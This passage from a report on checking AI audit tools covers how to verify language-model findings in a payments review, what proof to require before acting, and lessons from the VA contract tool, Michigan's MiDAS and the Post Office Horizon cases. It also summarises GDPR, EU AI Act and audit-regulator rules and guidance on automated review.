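5. A fixed formula combines their reports into a verdict. It ignores their written reasoning and stated confidence.

The researchers tested the system on 1,000 known violations and counted an answer as correct only if it gave both the right reported value and the right expected value. The system scored 87.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the fixed checks scored 86.7% without a language model. A single agent with access to the same tools scored 68.6%, so adding a model to good tools can make the result considerably worse.

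Removing the fixed checks had the largest effect. On a sample of 300 cases, the score fell from 88.7% to 62.0% with Sonnet and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Removing the requirement to run the checks lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 3.3 points and didn't change Sonnet's, presumably because Sonnet ran them anyway.

The agents helped more where the code had gaps. When the sign check skipped many kinds of figure, letting Sonnet report violations the code had missed raised the score by 14.7 points. With a fuller check, it raised the score by only two points. Doing the same with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, lowered the score in both cases. An organisation should therefore test whether its own model improves on the code's results before letting it override them.

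Checking whether the two Sonnet agents agreed was almost useless for spotting errors. They agreed on 992 of the 1,000 cases, and the system's answer was wrong in 12% of those. Yet the formula in the last step treats agreement as extra support. It gives a violation a weight of 0.70 if one agent reports a faulty breakdown and 0.91 if both do, even though both may be repeating the output of the same fixed check. Wang, Ai and colleagues warn that the resulting score is not a probability that the answer is correct.

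The test also favoured code, because all 1,000 violations were ones that a rule engine had already found. It included no correct filings, so it couldn't measure the false-alarm rate. The system requires agents to run the checks, but a check that returns "no data" still counts as having run, and the addition check can return "ok" after skipping totals with missing components. If an agent reaches its step limit, the system accepts its report even if some required checks haven't been run.

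A payments tool with the same loophole could run a refund check without the receipts ledger, find no refund and report the haulage firm's debt as confirmed. Each required check should therefore have three possible results: passed, failed and could not be completed. If a check could not be completed, the finding should go to a person.

### Dividing the work

Code should settle questions that have a definite answer in the data. A second model can flag possible problems in text that no fixed rule covers. A person needs to decide anything that depends on judgement or on a record outside the tool's files.

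| Check | Suitable questions in the payments review |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Do the cited payments exist? Do the amounts match and add up? Did two payments use the same supplier and invoice number? Which required files are missing? |
| A second model | Might this contract clause permit the charge? Could these two names be the same supplier? Does the written reason support the conclusion? |
| A person with the source record | Did the haulier return the money? Did the goods arrive? Did a manager approve the payment elsewhere? Was a false invoice deliberate? |

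It makes sense to run the code on every finding first, then give the second model the original documents without the tool's conclusion. A person should resolve any failed check or disagreement by opening the source record, and should also check a random sample of the findings that passed both automated checks, because the false haulage finding could have passed both.

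## How much proof to require before acting on a finding

How much checking a finding needs depends on what the organisation plans to do about it. In the invented payments review, an auditor might respond to the false haulage finding by opening another ledger, which would take a few minutes. Or the company might end its contract with the haulier, or accuse a clerk of deliberately paying the invoice twice.

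| Decision | What to check first | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Look further | That the cited records exist | Whoever received the finding |
| Correct an entry | The original document and any later correction | An accountant who did not make the entry |
| Stop a payment | The invoice, the delivery note, any refund or credit note, and the supplier's explanation | The payments manager, who also sets a date for releasing the money |
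| End a contract | The whole signed contract, the work it covers, the supplier's reply and the cost of a replacement | The budget holder, after hearing from the people who use the service and a lawyer |
| Accuse a person | Evidence of intent from outside the tool, innocent explanations and the person's own account | A senior manager outside the person's department, with legal advice |

An accountant can reverse a wrong correction with another entry, but a small supplier may miss its payroll while it waits for a stopped payment. Ending a contract is even harder to undo. FedScoop (2026) reports on an audit, unrelated to AI, of contract cuts at the US Department of Homeland Security. The department partially ended a contract to which it had allocated nearly $167 million, then spent more than $48 million on continuing work.

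The claim in each row is also stronger than the one before. Claims of a double payment, an unpaid debt and deliberate fraud each need their own evidence.

Sometimes the company has to act before it can finish checking. If a contractor's bank details may be forged, delaying a £14,750 payment by one day does little harm, but the company may never recover money sent to a thief. The payments manager can hold the payment at once and ring the contractor the same day.

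### When checking every finding is worth the cost

In this invented example, an auditor's time costs £40 an hour, so a half-hour check costs £20 and checking all 600 findings costs £12,000. As before, 420 are real problems and 180 are false alarms. The check catches 90% of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses 2% of the real problems. Acting on a real problem saves the company £500 on average.

The table compares the cost of acting on all 600 findings unchecked with the cost of checking them first.

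| Action | Harm from one false alarm | Cost without checking | Cost with checking | Chance of being real needed to justify acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the supplier for a statement | £20 | £3,600 | £16,560 | 4% |
| Hold the supplier's next payment | £150 | £27,000 | £18,900 | 23% |
| End the supplier's contract | £5,000 | £900,000 | £106,200 | 91% |

For a held payment, the £18,900 consists of £12,000 for the checks, £2,700 for the 18 false alarms that get through and £4,200 for the real problems that the checkers dismiss. Checking breaks even when a false alarm costs £100. If one costs less, the company would do better to act on the findings unchecked or check only a sample.

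The last column comes from comparing the £500 gained if the finding is real with the harm done if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when the chance that the finding is real exceeds the harm divided by the harm plus £500. The tool's 70% precision is therefore enough for holding a payment but not for ending a contract. After one check, about 96% of the findings that pass are real, which is above the 91% needed to end a contract. But the remaining false alarms would cost about £210 per finding on average, so a second check costing £100 would be worthwhile if it were as accurate as the first and made different mistakes.

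The break-even point also depends on the type of finding. About 90% of the possible duplicates are real, and checking them all saves money only if a false alarm costs more than about £320. About 30% of the possible contract breaches are real, and the break-even point for checking them is about £37. The company should therefore check every possible contract breach before holding a payment, but not every possible duplicate.

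These sums also leave out losses to other people. If a clerk loses a job over a false accusation, that loss may never appear in the company's accounts. Someone should therefore check every accusation, whatever the break-even figure.

### Contracts labelled for cancellation

In March 2025 a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote an AI tool to sort contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, and wrote the first version on the second day of the job. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and its list of flagged contracts.

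The tool prompted a language model to label a contract "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, if it did not directly support patient care. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts and valued about 1,100 at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct amounts were in public databases.

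In one case the model recorded every detail of a contract as "not found" and still labelled it munchable. The contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. ProPublica also found that clarifications added to the instructions after past errors dealt only with contracts the tool had failed to flag, not with those it had flagged wrongly.

Lavingia passed the list to VA employees and said no contract ended without human review. The department's press secretary said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". But employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before the tool existed, an internal email limited the case for keeping a contract to 255 characters. That is too short to explain what a complicated contract does, so any review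 based on it would have been weak.

Nobody has published an error rate for the list of flagged contracts. ProPublica found that the VA later cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This doesn't prove that the tool caused those cancellations, or that all of them were mistakes. The department could have estimated the error rate to within about ten percentage points by having experts read a random sample of 100 flagged contracts in full.

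The remedy is also unclear. Lavingia said VA staff corrected the wrong contract values. A congressional staffer quoted in Federal News Network's *VA cuts support work for new EHR after canceling hundreds of contracts* (2025) said the department had reinstated some cancelled contracts, but those were from the earlier round.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) used fixed rules, not a language model, to find people who had wrongly claimed unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could also decide that they had committed fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked.

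The system compared benefit claims with wages reported by employers. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, the system spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The system would record the worker as earning $500 in every week, including the eight without work.

It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. The email announcing the questionnaire did not mention fraud. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 by post, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did anyone who chose "I needed the money" as the reason for claiming, even if they denied giving false information on purpose. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380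 in penalties.

Staff could take over most of these steps, but they decided cases by the same rules as the software, so they could add little independent judgement about intent.

The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud cases in which nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Officials reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 44,000 cases (70%) in total. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives a higher figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

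In most of the reversed cases, the system had correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly accused the claimant of intentional fraud. The evidence could justify asking for the money back, but not imposing the penalty.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and began refunding more than $20.8 million after the review. Michigan also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit (State of Michigan, 2022). A court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Some of them had waited almost a decade.

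### The Post Office's Horizon records

Horizon is accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, that the UK Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It was not a language model either, and it did not look for fraud. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made it show losses that had never happened. The Post Office demanded this money from the postmasters who ran the branches. Between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted postmasters and their staff in England and Wales, using Horizon data as evidence that money was missing.

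A shortfall was the gap between the cash in a branch and the amount that should have been there according to Horizon. Counting the cash again would only have confirmed the gap. To test the finding, an investigator needed evidence about the transactions from outside Horizon, or evidence about faults in the software.

People who could have provided the second kind of evidence already knew of the problem. The inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses. It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known. The Post Office still maintained that the data were always accurate.

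The courts did not correct this for years. English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which left postmasters unable to challenge Horizon effectively. The inquiry estimates that courts acquitted only about 7.5% of those prosecuted.

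No error rate exists for the shortfalls Horizon reported. The inquiry concluded that many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted and many thousands wrongly held responsible for losses, but that it is almost impossible to count accurately everyone harmed. In 2019 a High Court judge accepted the main arguments of about 555 claimants, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing convictions. By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

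Both cases show the danger of treating a system's output as proof and leaving the accused person to disprove it. The same danger applies to language models, although the error rates from Michigan can't predict how often one will be wrong about a ledger. A language model's finding could also be harder to disprove. Investigators could read MiDAS's rules and work out why it had flagged someone, but a language model may give a persuasive reason that had little to do with how it reached its finding.

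### What a person named in a finding needs

Suppose the tool in the payments review reports that a purchasing clerk split a £12,000 order into two £6,000 orders to avoid the manager's approval required above £10,000. To contest this, the clerk needs both orders, the approval log, the delivery notes, and the tool's original output with a list of the files it searched. These records might show that two factories ordered separately.

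The clerk also needs the exact rule in force on the date of the orders. If the limit applies to each delivery rather than each project, there may have been no breach. An accusation of "unusual purchasing pattern" would be useless to the clerk, because no document could disprove it.

Michigan sent claimants two notices with the same title and form number, often with different case numbers, and neither mentioned the other. One explained the overpayment, while the other alleged intentional deception without saying why the state thought it was intentional. In 2016 the state's auditor general put the failure to give claimants the facts and rationale in its most serious category.

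Finally, the clerk needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision and who can consider new evidence and overturn the result. Penalties should wait until the review is over. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman, a claimant, protested on time against a demand for $19,910. The agency seized his tax refund anyway, then declared its own findings void three months later and returned the money.

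An organisation should check a finding before accusing anyone, even if the person can appeal. Appeals resolved 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases, but about 44,000 wrong findings stood until the state reviewed cases that nobody had appealed. Even if an investigator has to keep a suspicion quiet at first, the person suspected should see the evidence before anyone makes a decision, and their silence should never count as an admission.

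### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

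An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an audit tool's findings if managers nearly always follow them. Article 22 protects individuals, so it would cover the purchasing clerk but not a haulage company.

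In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that permit more automated decisions, but people must still be able to make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those meant for decisions about promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating workers. A tool that only matches invoices to payments would probably fall outside this category, but one that ranks employees by how suspicious their approvals look could fall inside it. An employer using a high-risk system must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The postponement doesn't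 affect the GDPR, which already applies.

American protections against the state are less settled. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people in Bauserman's position could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, decided in June 2023, a federal appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity from the four remaining claims. It held that the notices and appeal steps those claimants had received violated no clearly established law, but did not decide whether they were adequate. An organisation that only avoids liability could therefore still treat people unfairly.

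### Real problems that managers dismiss

Postmasters began reporting that Horizon produced false data almost as soon as it arrived. The Post Office rejected their complaints for years, though they were true, and accepted false findings against postmasters. It had reason to want the complaints to be wrong, because accepting them would have cast doubt on its prosecutions and the debts it was collecting.

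Efforts to correct one kind of error can produce the other. A contractor recommended automation at Michigan's unemployment agency partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they thought was too punitive, and the contractor wanted to change that culture. Automation led to tens of thousands of false accusations. Some years later the agency made the opposite mistake, paying more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). The agency missed these problems, and there is no sign that managers had seen and dismissed them.

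Distrust of a tool can be expensive even when it is understandable. In the payments review, 140 of the 200 possible contract breaches are false alarms. A manager who got tired of them and dismissed all 200 would be right 70% of the time but would miss 60 real breaches. At £500 each, those breaches are worth £30,000, while checking all 200 would cost £4,000.

Dismissing a finding should require a record that disproves it, such as the bank entry for a haulier's refund. The head of the department under review can supply that record but shouldn't close the case. Someone outside the department should also recheck a random sample of dismissals and every dismissal above a set amount.

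The company can look for managers who dismiss too many findings, but it has to compare each manager's dismissals with the false-alarm rate for the same kinds of findings. Suppose one manager dismisses 18 of 25 findings when 30% of all findings are false alarms. Chance alone would almost never produce that many dismissals. But if all 25 findings concern possible contract breaches, and about 70% of those are false alarms, an honest review would dismiss about 17 or 18.

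## What audit rules require of automated reviewers, and what they should require

Auditors who use AI tools have to follow professional standards, but most of what regulators have written specifically about AI is only guidance.

In the United States, the PCAOB's standards bind anyone who audits a listed company. Many other countries have adopted the IAASB's international standards, including ISQM 1, which requires every audit firm to have a system for managing the quality of its work. The PCAOB's equivalent, QC 1000, was due as of August to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). Its content may still change, because the PCAOB proposed in June to drop parts of it.

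The FRC has published three guidance documents since June 2025, and the IAASB published its first guide to AI tools in November 2026. In October, the American Institute of CPAs issued a practice aid for auditors that deals separately with AI that a company uses to prepare its accounts and AI that auditors use to examine them (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

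A firm can depart from guidance, but it may have to explain why if an audit goes wrong. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects the FRC to ask an audit firm under investigation why it chose a tool, how it tested the tool, how much the audit team used it, how the team reviewed the results and why they considered them reliable. A firm that could not answer would find it hard to defend itself, even if it had broken no rule about AI.

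### American rules on flagged and unflagged items

In 2024 the PCAOB amended two of its standards to cover "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to analyse electronic information. The changes apply to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so for companies that report by calendar year they first affect the 2026 accounts. The amendments do not specifically address AI. They seem to cover an AI tool that sorts payments, but they do not address problems peculiar to language models, such as invented invoices.

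An auditor testing the details of an account may use software to pick out items for investigation. The auditor must then determine whether those items, alone or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. According to the SEC's notice of the amendments, several people asked whether auditors had to check every flagged item or could take a sample. The PCAOB left this to the auditor's judgement.

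It does allow auditors to investigate some items as a group. In its example, customers' payments differ from their invoices only because of exchange rates, and the contracts allow for this. In the invented payments review, 90 of the 200 possible contract breaches might come from one supplier that raised its prices on 1 July. A signed amendment could clear all 90 if the auditor confirms that each order came after that date and that the new price matches. Findings with nothing in common would need separate checks.

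An auditor who selects particular items for testing must also consider whether there is a reasonable possibility that the rest contain a material misstatement, and test them if there is. The PCAOB warns that even when software finds that every quantity a company invoiced matches the quantity it shipped, the auditor may need to examine evidence from outsiders, such as customers' orders, because the company produced both sets of figures.

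Another amendment covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and passed on to the auditor, such as a bank statement or a customer's order. The auditor must find out where the information came from and what the company did to it. The auditor then tests either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent improper changes. Converting dates to the American format would be harmless, but altering an amount would not. The PCAOB (2025) later published examples to help firms apply this rule.

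The rule would cover the scanned supplier invoices if an external auditor were auditing the manufacturer in the payments review. But it concerns changes the company made before handing them over, and the tool can introduce an error afterwards by misreading £18,400 as £13,400. The general duty to obtain reliable evidence still applies to that error, but a rule that specifically required auditors to compare the tool's data with the original scans would make the check harder to overlook.

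The PCAOB may go further. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* reports that this spring board member George Botic invited suggestions for updating audit standards in light of AI.

### International and internal audit standards

In August 2026 the IAASB proposed a new version of ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the changes. Auditors must currently *consider* whether information is relevant and reliable. Under the proposal they would have to *evaluate* this, and obtain evidence of reliability by testing the controls over the information or by some other procedure.

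The proposal lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. For the haulage firm's invoice, accuracy would mean that the amount is right, and authenticity would mean that the haulier issued it. Auditors would decide which attributes matter for the purpose at hand, and would not have to consider the authenticity of every document. Completeness would matter most for the claim that the haulier owed £48,200, because the missing receipts ledger made the claim false.

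Information would become audit evidence only after an auditor had applied audit procedures to it. A tool's paragraph about a duplicate payment would therefore not count as evidence just because it appeared in a report. However, an auditor might argue that running the ledger through the tool was an audit procedure. If that argument were accepted, the wording would exclude very little, and protection against unreliable findings would depend mostly on the duty to evaluate reliability.

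A related IAASB proposal would change how auditors respond to risk. They could not design their work to favour evidence that supports the accounts over evidence that contradicts them. They would also no longer have to test the figures directly in every material area. Where the risk is lower, testing the company's controls could be enough. If one of those controls were an AI tool that screened payments, the auditor's conclusion could depend largely on how well that tool worked. To balance this freedom, the proposal would require auditors to stand back at the end and judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

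Comments are due by 15 December 2026. The new standards would apply to accounting periods that begin about 18 months after final approval, so they are unlikely to affect an audit before mid-2028.

The IAASB's guidance is moving faster. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) describes the first of four guides on AI tools. This guide explains what counts as an AI tool, the stages of its life, and how responsibility is divided between the firm and the team on each audit. It adds no requirements. The other three guides, on testing before use, oversight during an audit and monitoring afterwards, are due in 2027. More than 240 people took part in earlier discussions, where a key message was that the existing quality standards were sound but firms needed practical help to apply them to AI.

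The IIA's Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025, require internal auditors to gather relevant, reliable and sufficient information, and to document their work so that another competent person could repeat it and get the same results. This is difficult with a language model, which may answer the same question differently the next day. In the payments review, the team should record the check against the bank statement as well as the question and the answer, because a colleague can repeat that check without the tool.

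### The FRC's three risks and four remedies

The FRC says its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI is the first from any audit regulator. The guidance is for the central teams that build tools and audit methods, and it divides the risks to audit quality into three categories.

The tool's output may be deficient, for example because the model has invented a record or left one out. The auditor may misuse sound output, for example by mistaking a summary of leases for a summary of whole contracts. Or the firm's methodology may permit an approach that doesn't meet auditing standards, even though the tool works and staff use it as instructed.

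The problem with methodology is the least obvious. Suppose an audit team used to check 60 payments against bank statements and now has a tool that compares all 120,000 with scanned invoices. The new procedure covers far more payments but provides weaker evidence about each one. The FRC accepts that nobody may be able to compare the two procedures numerically. It allows a firm to replace a procedure with a less persuasive one, as long as the firm doesn't overstate what the new procedure proves and the audit as a whole still meets the standards.

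The remedies for deficient output fall into four groups: the design of the system, *certification* (the firm's own process for approving a tool), staff training and rules for use, and human review. A well-designed system might split a long task into short steps, require a citation for every claim and leave arithmetic to ordinary code. Good design matters especially for agents, because one component can magnify another's small error. Reviewing work partway through also helps, because it can catch a mistake before later steps build on it.

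A firm can rely less on one remedy if it relies more on another. If a tool performs well in tests and staff know how to use it, reviewers may not need to check as much. But if auditors write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are a poorer guide to how the tool will perform on a real audit, and the review should be more thorough.

### Certification by tool and use

The guidance assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, not for everything it can do. In the invented payments review, about 90% of the possible duplicates the tool flags are real problems, compared with 30% of the possible contract breaches, so approval for finding duplicates would be no reason to trust it to find contract breaches.

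Certification can cover what goes into the tool, how its parts fit together and what comes out. Audit firms usually can't inspect a language model's training data because the supplier may not share it, so they must rely more on testing the output. The FRC suggests testing with ordinary cases, unusual cases, a wide variety of cases, and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It sets no pass mark. The acceptable number of errors depends on how the auditor will use the output and how closely someone will review it.

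A firm may let a few teams use a tool that it has not finished certifying. These teams often also carry out the usual procedures in full, much as KPMG ran its experimental audit alongside an ordinary one.

The FRC gives five reasons for certifying a tool again:

- an update materially changes its performance
- the firm wants to use it for something materially different
- users notice problems
- standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's policies change
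- a set amount of time has passed

A firm shouldn't wait for a material change before retesting a tool, because it can't tell whether an update has changed the tool's performance without testing it. Instead, it could keep a fixed set of test cases, such as a ledger with 50 seeded errors, and run the tool on them after every update. If the tool found 40 errors last month and finds 29 today, the firm should suspend it and investigate. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, since the update could have damaged the tool's performance on something the test set doesn't cover.

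Firms also need to monitor tools after approving them. The FRC (2025) reviewed how Britain's six largest audit firms certify new technology. UKTN's *Audit regulator publishes first ever guidance on AI use* (2025) reports that the regulator saw "no formal monitoring performed" of how AI tools affected audit quality. The firms therefore had no systematic way of knowing whether the tools made audits worse.

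### Reading every minute but not every contract

The FRC's two invented examples show how testing before use can replace checking afterwards. In one, a tool summarises a company's board minutes. The auditor still has to read the minutes, and must look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what they know of the company or affects their view of its risks. The tool therefore saves little reading, but it is useful for directing the auditor's attention and picking out themes that run through several meetings.

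In the other example, a tool scores sales contracts for risk, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. Nobody reviews the tool's classification of each contract. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits their understanding of the company, and decides any questions that the tool refers to them. The firm therefore tests the tool more heavily before use. It tests each prompt separately, uses contracts that vary in sector and terminology, and then tests the whole tool. It treats performance in these tests as a good proxy for performance on real audits.

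The difference is sensible because a year of board minutes is short enough to read, while reading every contract would defeat the purpose of the tool. The contract tool also only selects contracts for the auditor to test, and the evidence comes from those tests. Because the auditor reads all the minutes, the firm can certify a summariser that makes more mistakes.

The weakness in the contract example is that the auditor doesn't check the contracts the tool leaves out. Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts, 50 of them risky. The tool found 90% of the risky contracts in the firm's tests, so the firm expects it to miss five. But this company's lawyers use unfamiliar terms, and the tool selects only 20 contracts. The auditor tests those 20, finds that all of them are risky, and doesn't learn that the tool missed the other 30.

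In its example, the FRC tells auditors to watch for signs of unexpected risk in the unselected contracts while they test the selected ones. A random sample of the unselected contracts would be a much more direct test. An auditor who checked 100 of those 980 contracts at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30.

### When an auditor's tool becomes a sales pitch

On 16 November 2026 the FRC published further guidance on how audit firms can stay independent, meaning free from bias, when their technology produces insights a client might find useful. Wraight (2026) explains in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* that the guidance applies existing ethical rules and adds no new ones.

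An external auditor of the manufacturer might find that its payment system accepts the same invoice twice. If this is a significant weakness, auditing standards require the auditor to report it to those who oversee the company, and reporting it doesn't threaten the auditor's independence. But if the tool also shows that the packaging supplier charges more than its rivals, the auditor might offer a monthly report on purchasing. That work isn't part of the audit and could cause several problems.

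The FRC identifies four threats. If the auditor's advice starts to determine which suppliers the company uses, the auditor is helping to run the business (a management threat). The auditor may later have to audit the results of that advice (self-review). The auditor could use the reports as a demonstration to win more work, particularly if the company has no such technology itself (self-interest). And regular advice unrelated to the audit could make the auditor look too close to management (familiarity). Similar questions arise if the auditor lets the company use the tool directly.

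*UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the FRC told firms not to overhype AI to sell extra services. The warning also matters for verification, because a firm that hopes to sell its tool to clients has a reason to talk about the problems the tool found but not the ones it missed.

### Certify the tool or test its outputs?

Regulators could focus on whether a firm chose and tested its tool properly, or on whether each audit's evidence is good enough. The FRC's guidance gives certification a large role. The PCAOB's amendments are about evidence, and leave a tool's suitability to the firm's system of quality control.

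There is a good case for judging an AI tool only by its outputs. An auditor needs to know whether this company paid this haulier twice, which a certificate for the tool can't show. Suppliers update models often, so a certificate may describe a version that no longer exists. Staff may also check less carefully once the firm has approved a tool. Some firms want regulators to focus on results more broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) quotes the firm RSM, which wants PCAOB inspectors to ask whether auditors used sound judgement and not to dwell on "documentation formalities".

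A single audit team sees too few outputs to notice rare errors. If 2% of a tool's outputs are seriously wrong and each team checks 30, about 55% of teams will find nothing wrong (0.98^30). If fifty teams report their results to the firm, it will have about 30 errors from 1,500 outputs, enough to show a pattern. Only the firm can collect this evidence and withdraw the tool from every audit at once.

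Output checks may also miss errors made early in a tool's work. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Grant Thornton* (2026), a Greek news report, David Gartside, head of digital technology at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, thinks someone who handles only the last stage of an agent's work may be unable to spot a basic error made at the start. He compares the danger to complacency in partly self-driving cars. For example, a tool that loads the wrong year's contracts could produce an orderly report in which every cited clause exists.

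Firms should therefore both certify a tool and test it on a sample from each audit, but how much of each they need depends on how the auditor will use the tool. If the auditor will check every output against the records, light certification may be enough. If the auditor will accept thousands of items because the tool didn't flag them, the firm needs strong test results and a fresh sample from the audit itself. Certification is weaker evidence when a firm certifies its own product, because the people who approve the tool work for the business that paid to build it.

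### The case against strict rules

Strict rules could prevent auditors from using a tool that makes mistakes but still improves the audit. The tool flagged 420 of the roughly 659 real problems in the invented payments and missed an estimated 239. A perfect hand check of 60 random payments would find none of the 659 problems about 72% of the time. A rule that banned any tool with less than 90% recall could leave the auditor with only the hand-checked sample.

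The FRC accepts a higher risk of faulty output if the procedure still lowers the overall risk that the auditor will give a wrong opinion. When the PCAOB amended its standards, it was concerned by its own research suggesting that some auditors avoided data analysis for fear of how regulators would treat it. It chose broad principles partly so that the rules could adapt to new technology, and it rejected an investor group's suggestion that it require auditors to use certain tools.

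Detailed rules would also be a heavier burden for smaller firms, because a firm with 40 clients has far fewer to spread the cost of certification across than one with thousands. This could leave the largest firms with even less competition.

Light rules also carry a risk. Wendy Russell, who leads Grant Thornton's audit practice in Britain, told the Financial Times that the pursuit of faster and cheaper automated audits could become a "race to the bottom". Some evidence of this pressure comes from the Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), which reports that KPMG International negotiated lower fees with its own auditor by arguing that AI would make the work cheaper. If clients take all the savings from AI as lower fees, little money will remain for checking the AI's work.

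The 72% figure also supports using AI only if the auditor keeps checking. An auditor who dropped the manual sample and accepted the tool's list without reading it could easily do a worse audit than before. Rules that require firms to measure and record a tool's performance are therefore easier to justify than rules that set a minimum score.

### Seven possible requirements

The table separates what rules and guidance already provide from what would be new.

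| Requirement | What exists now | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rates for each use | FRC guidance suggests testing each tool for each use, with no pass mark | A duty to measure precision and recall |
| A sample of unflagged items | Auditors of US-listed companies must consider whether untested items could hide a material misstatement | A random sample whenever the auditor relies on a tool's silence |
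| Fixed versions and logs | Binding rules on documenting an audit, and FRC guidance on version control | A duty to save the version and log behind each finding |
| A stated search scope | FRC guidance suggests that outputs refer to the information considered | A list of searched and missing records in every report |
| A named person responsible | The human auditor is responsible for the audit | A named owner for each approved use of a tool |
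| Disclosure of AI use | FRC guidance expects a record on the audit file | A statement to the audit committee and shareholders |
| Access for outside inspectors | Regulators inspect audit work | Access to the tool itself, to run test cases |

Measured error rates would give managers and auditors better evidence than a supplier's assurance that a tool is "highly accurate". If each check takes half an hour at £40 an hour (both figures are invented), checking 100 flagged payments costs £2,000 for each use. The main objection is that results from tidy test data may not hold for a client with messy records. A firm should therefore report the range around each estimate and describe the data used to produce it. Regulators could also lower the cost for small firms by publishing shared test sets, though they would have to keep some cases secret to stop developers tuning their tools to them.

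In the payments review, checking a sample of 1,500 unflagged payments would cost £30,000, compared with £12,000 for all 600 flagged ones. An external auditor may reasonably object that most missed duplicates are too small to affect the accounts. The requirement could allow for this by letting the auditor check every unflagged payment above a set amount and only a small random sample of the rest. A firm could then combine the small samples from many audits to estimate what the tool generally misses. Each team would still need to look for anything unusual about its own client, because a tool that performs well on average can still perform very badly for one client.

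Someone who disputes a finding or wants to repeat the work behind it needs to know which version of the tool produced it and which files that version opened. KPMG's experimental system kept a timestamped log of its agents' interactions with documents, down to individual characters. PCAOB rules already require records that would let an experienced auditor new to the engagement understand the work, but those records may not be enough to rerun it. More detailed records take up storage, and the confidential data in them must be protected. Suppliers also retire old models, and an old version may be worse than its replacement. It would be reasonable to use one version throughout an audit where the supplier allows it, and to save the outputs and the log in every case.

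Stating the search scope is probably the easiest of the seven requirements to meet, because ordinary software can use the log to list what was searched. Suppliers might respond with a standard paragraph of limitations, so the rule should require them to name particular records for each type of finding.

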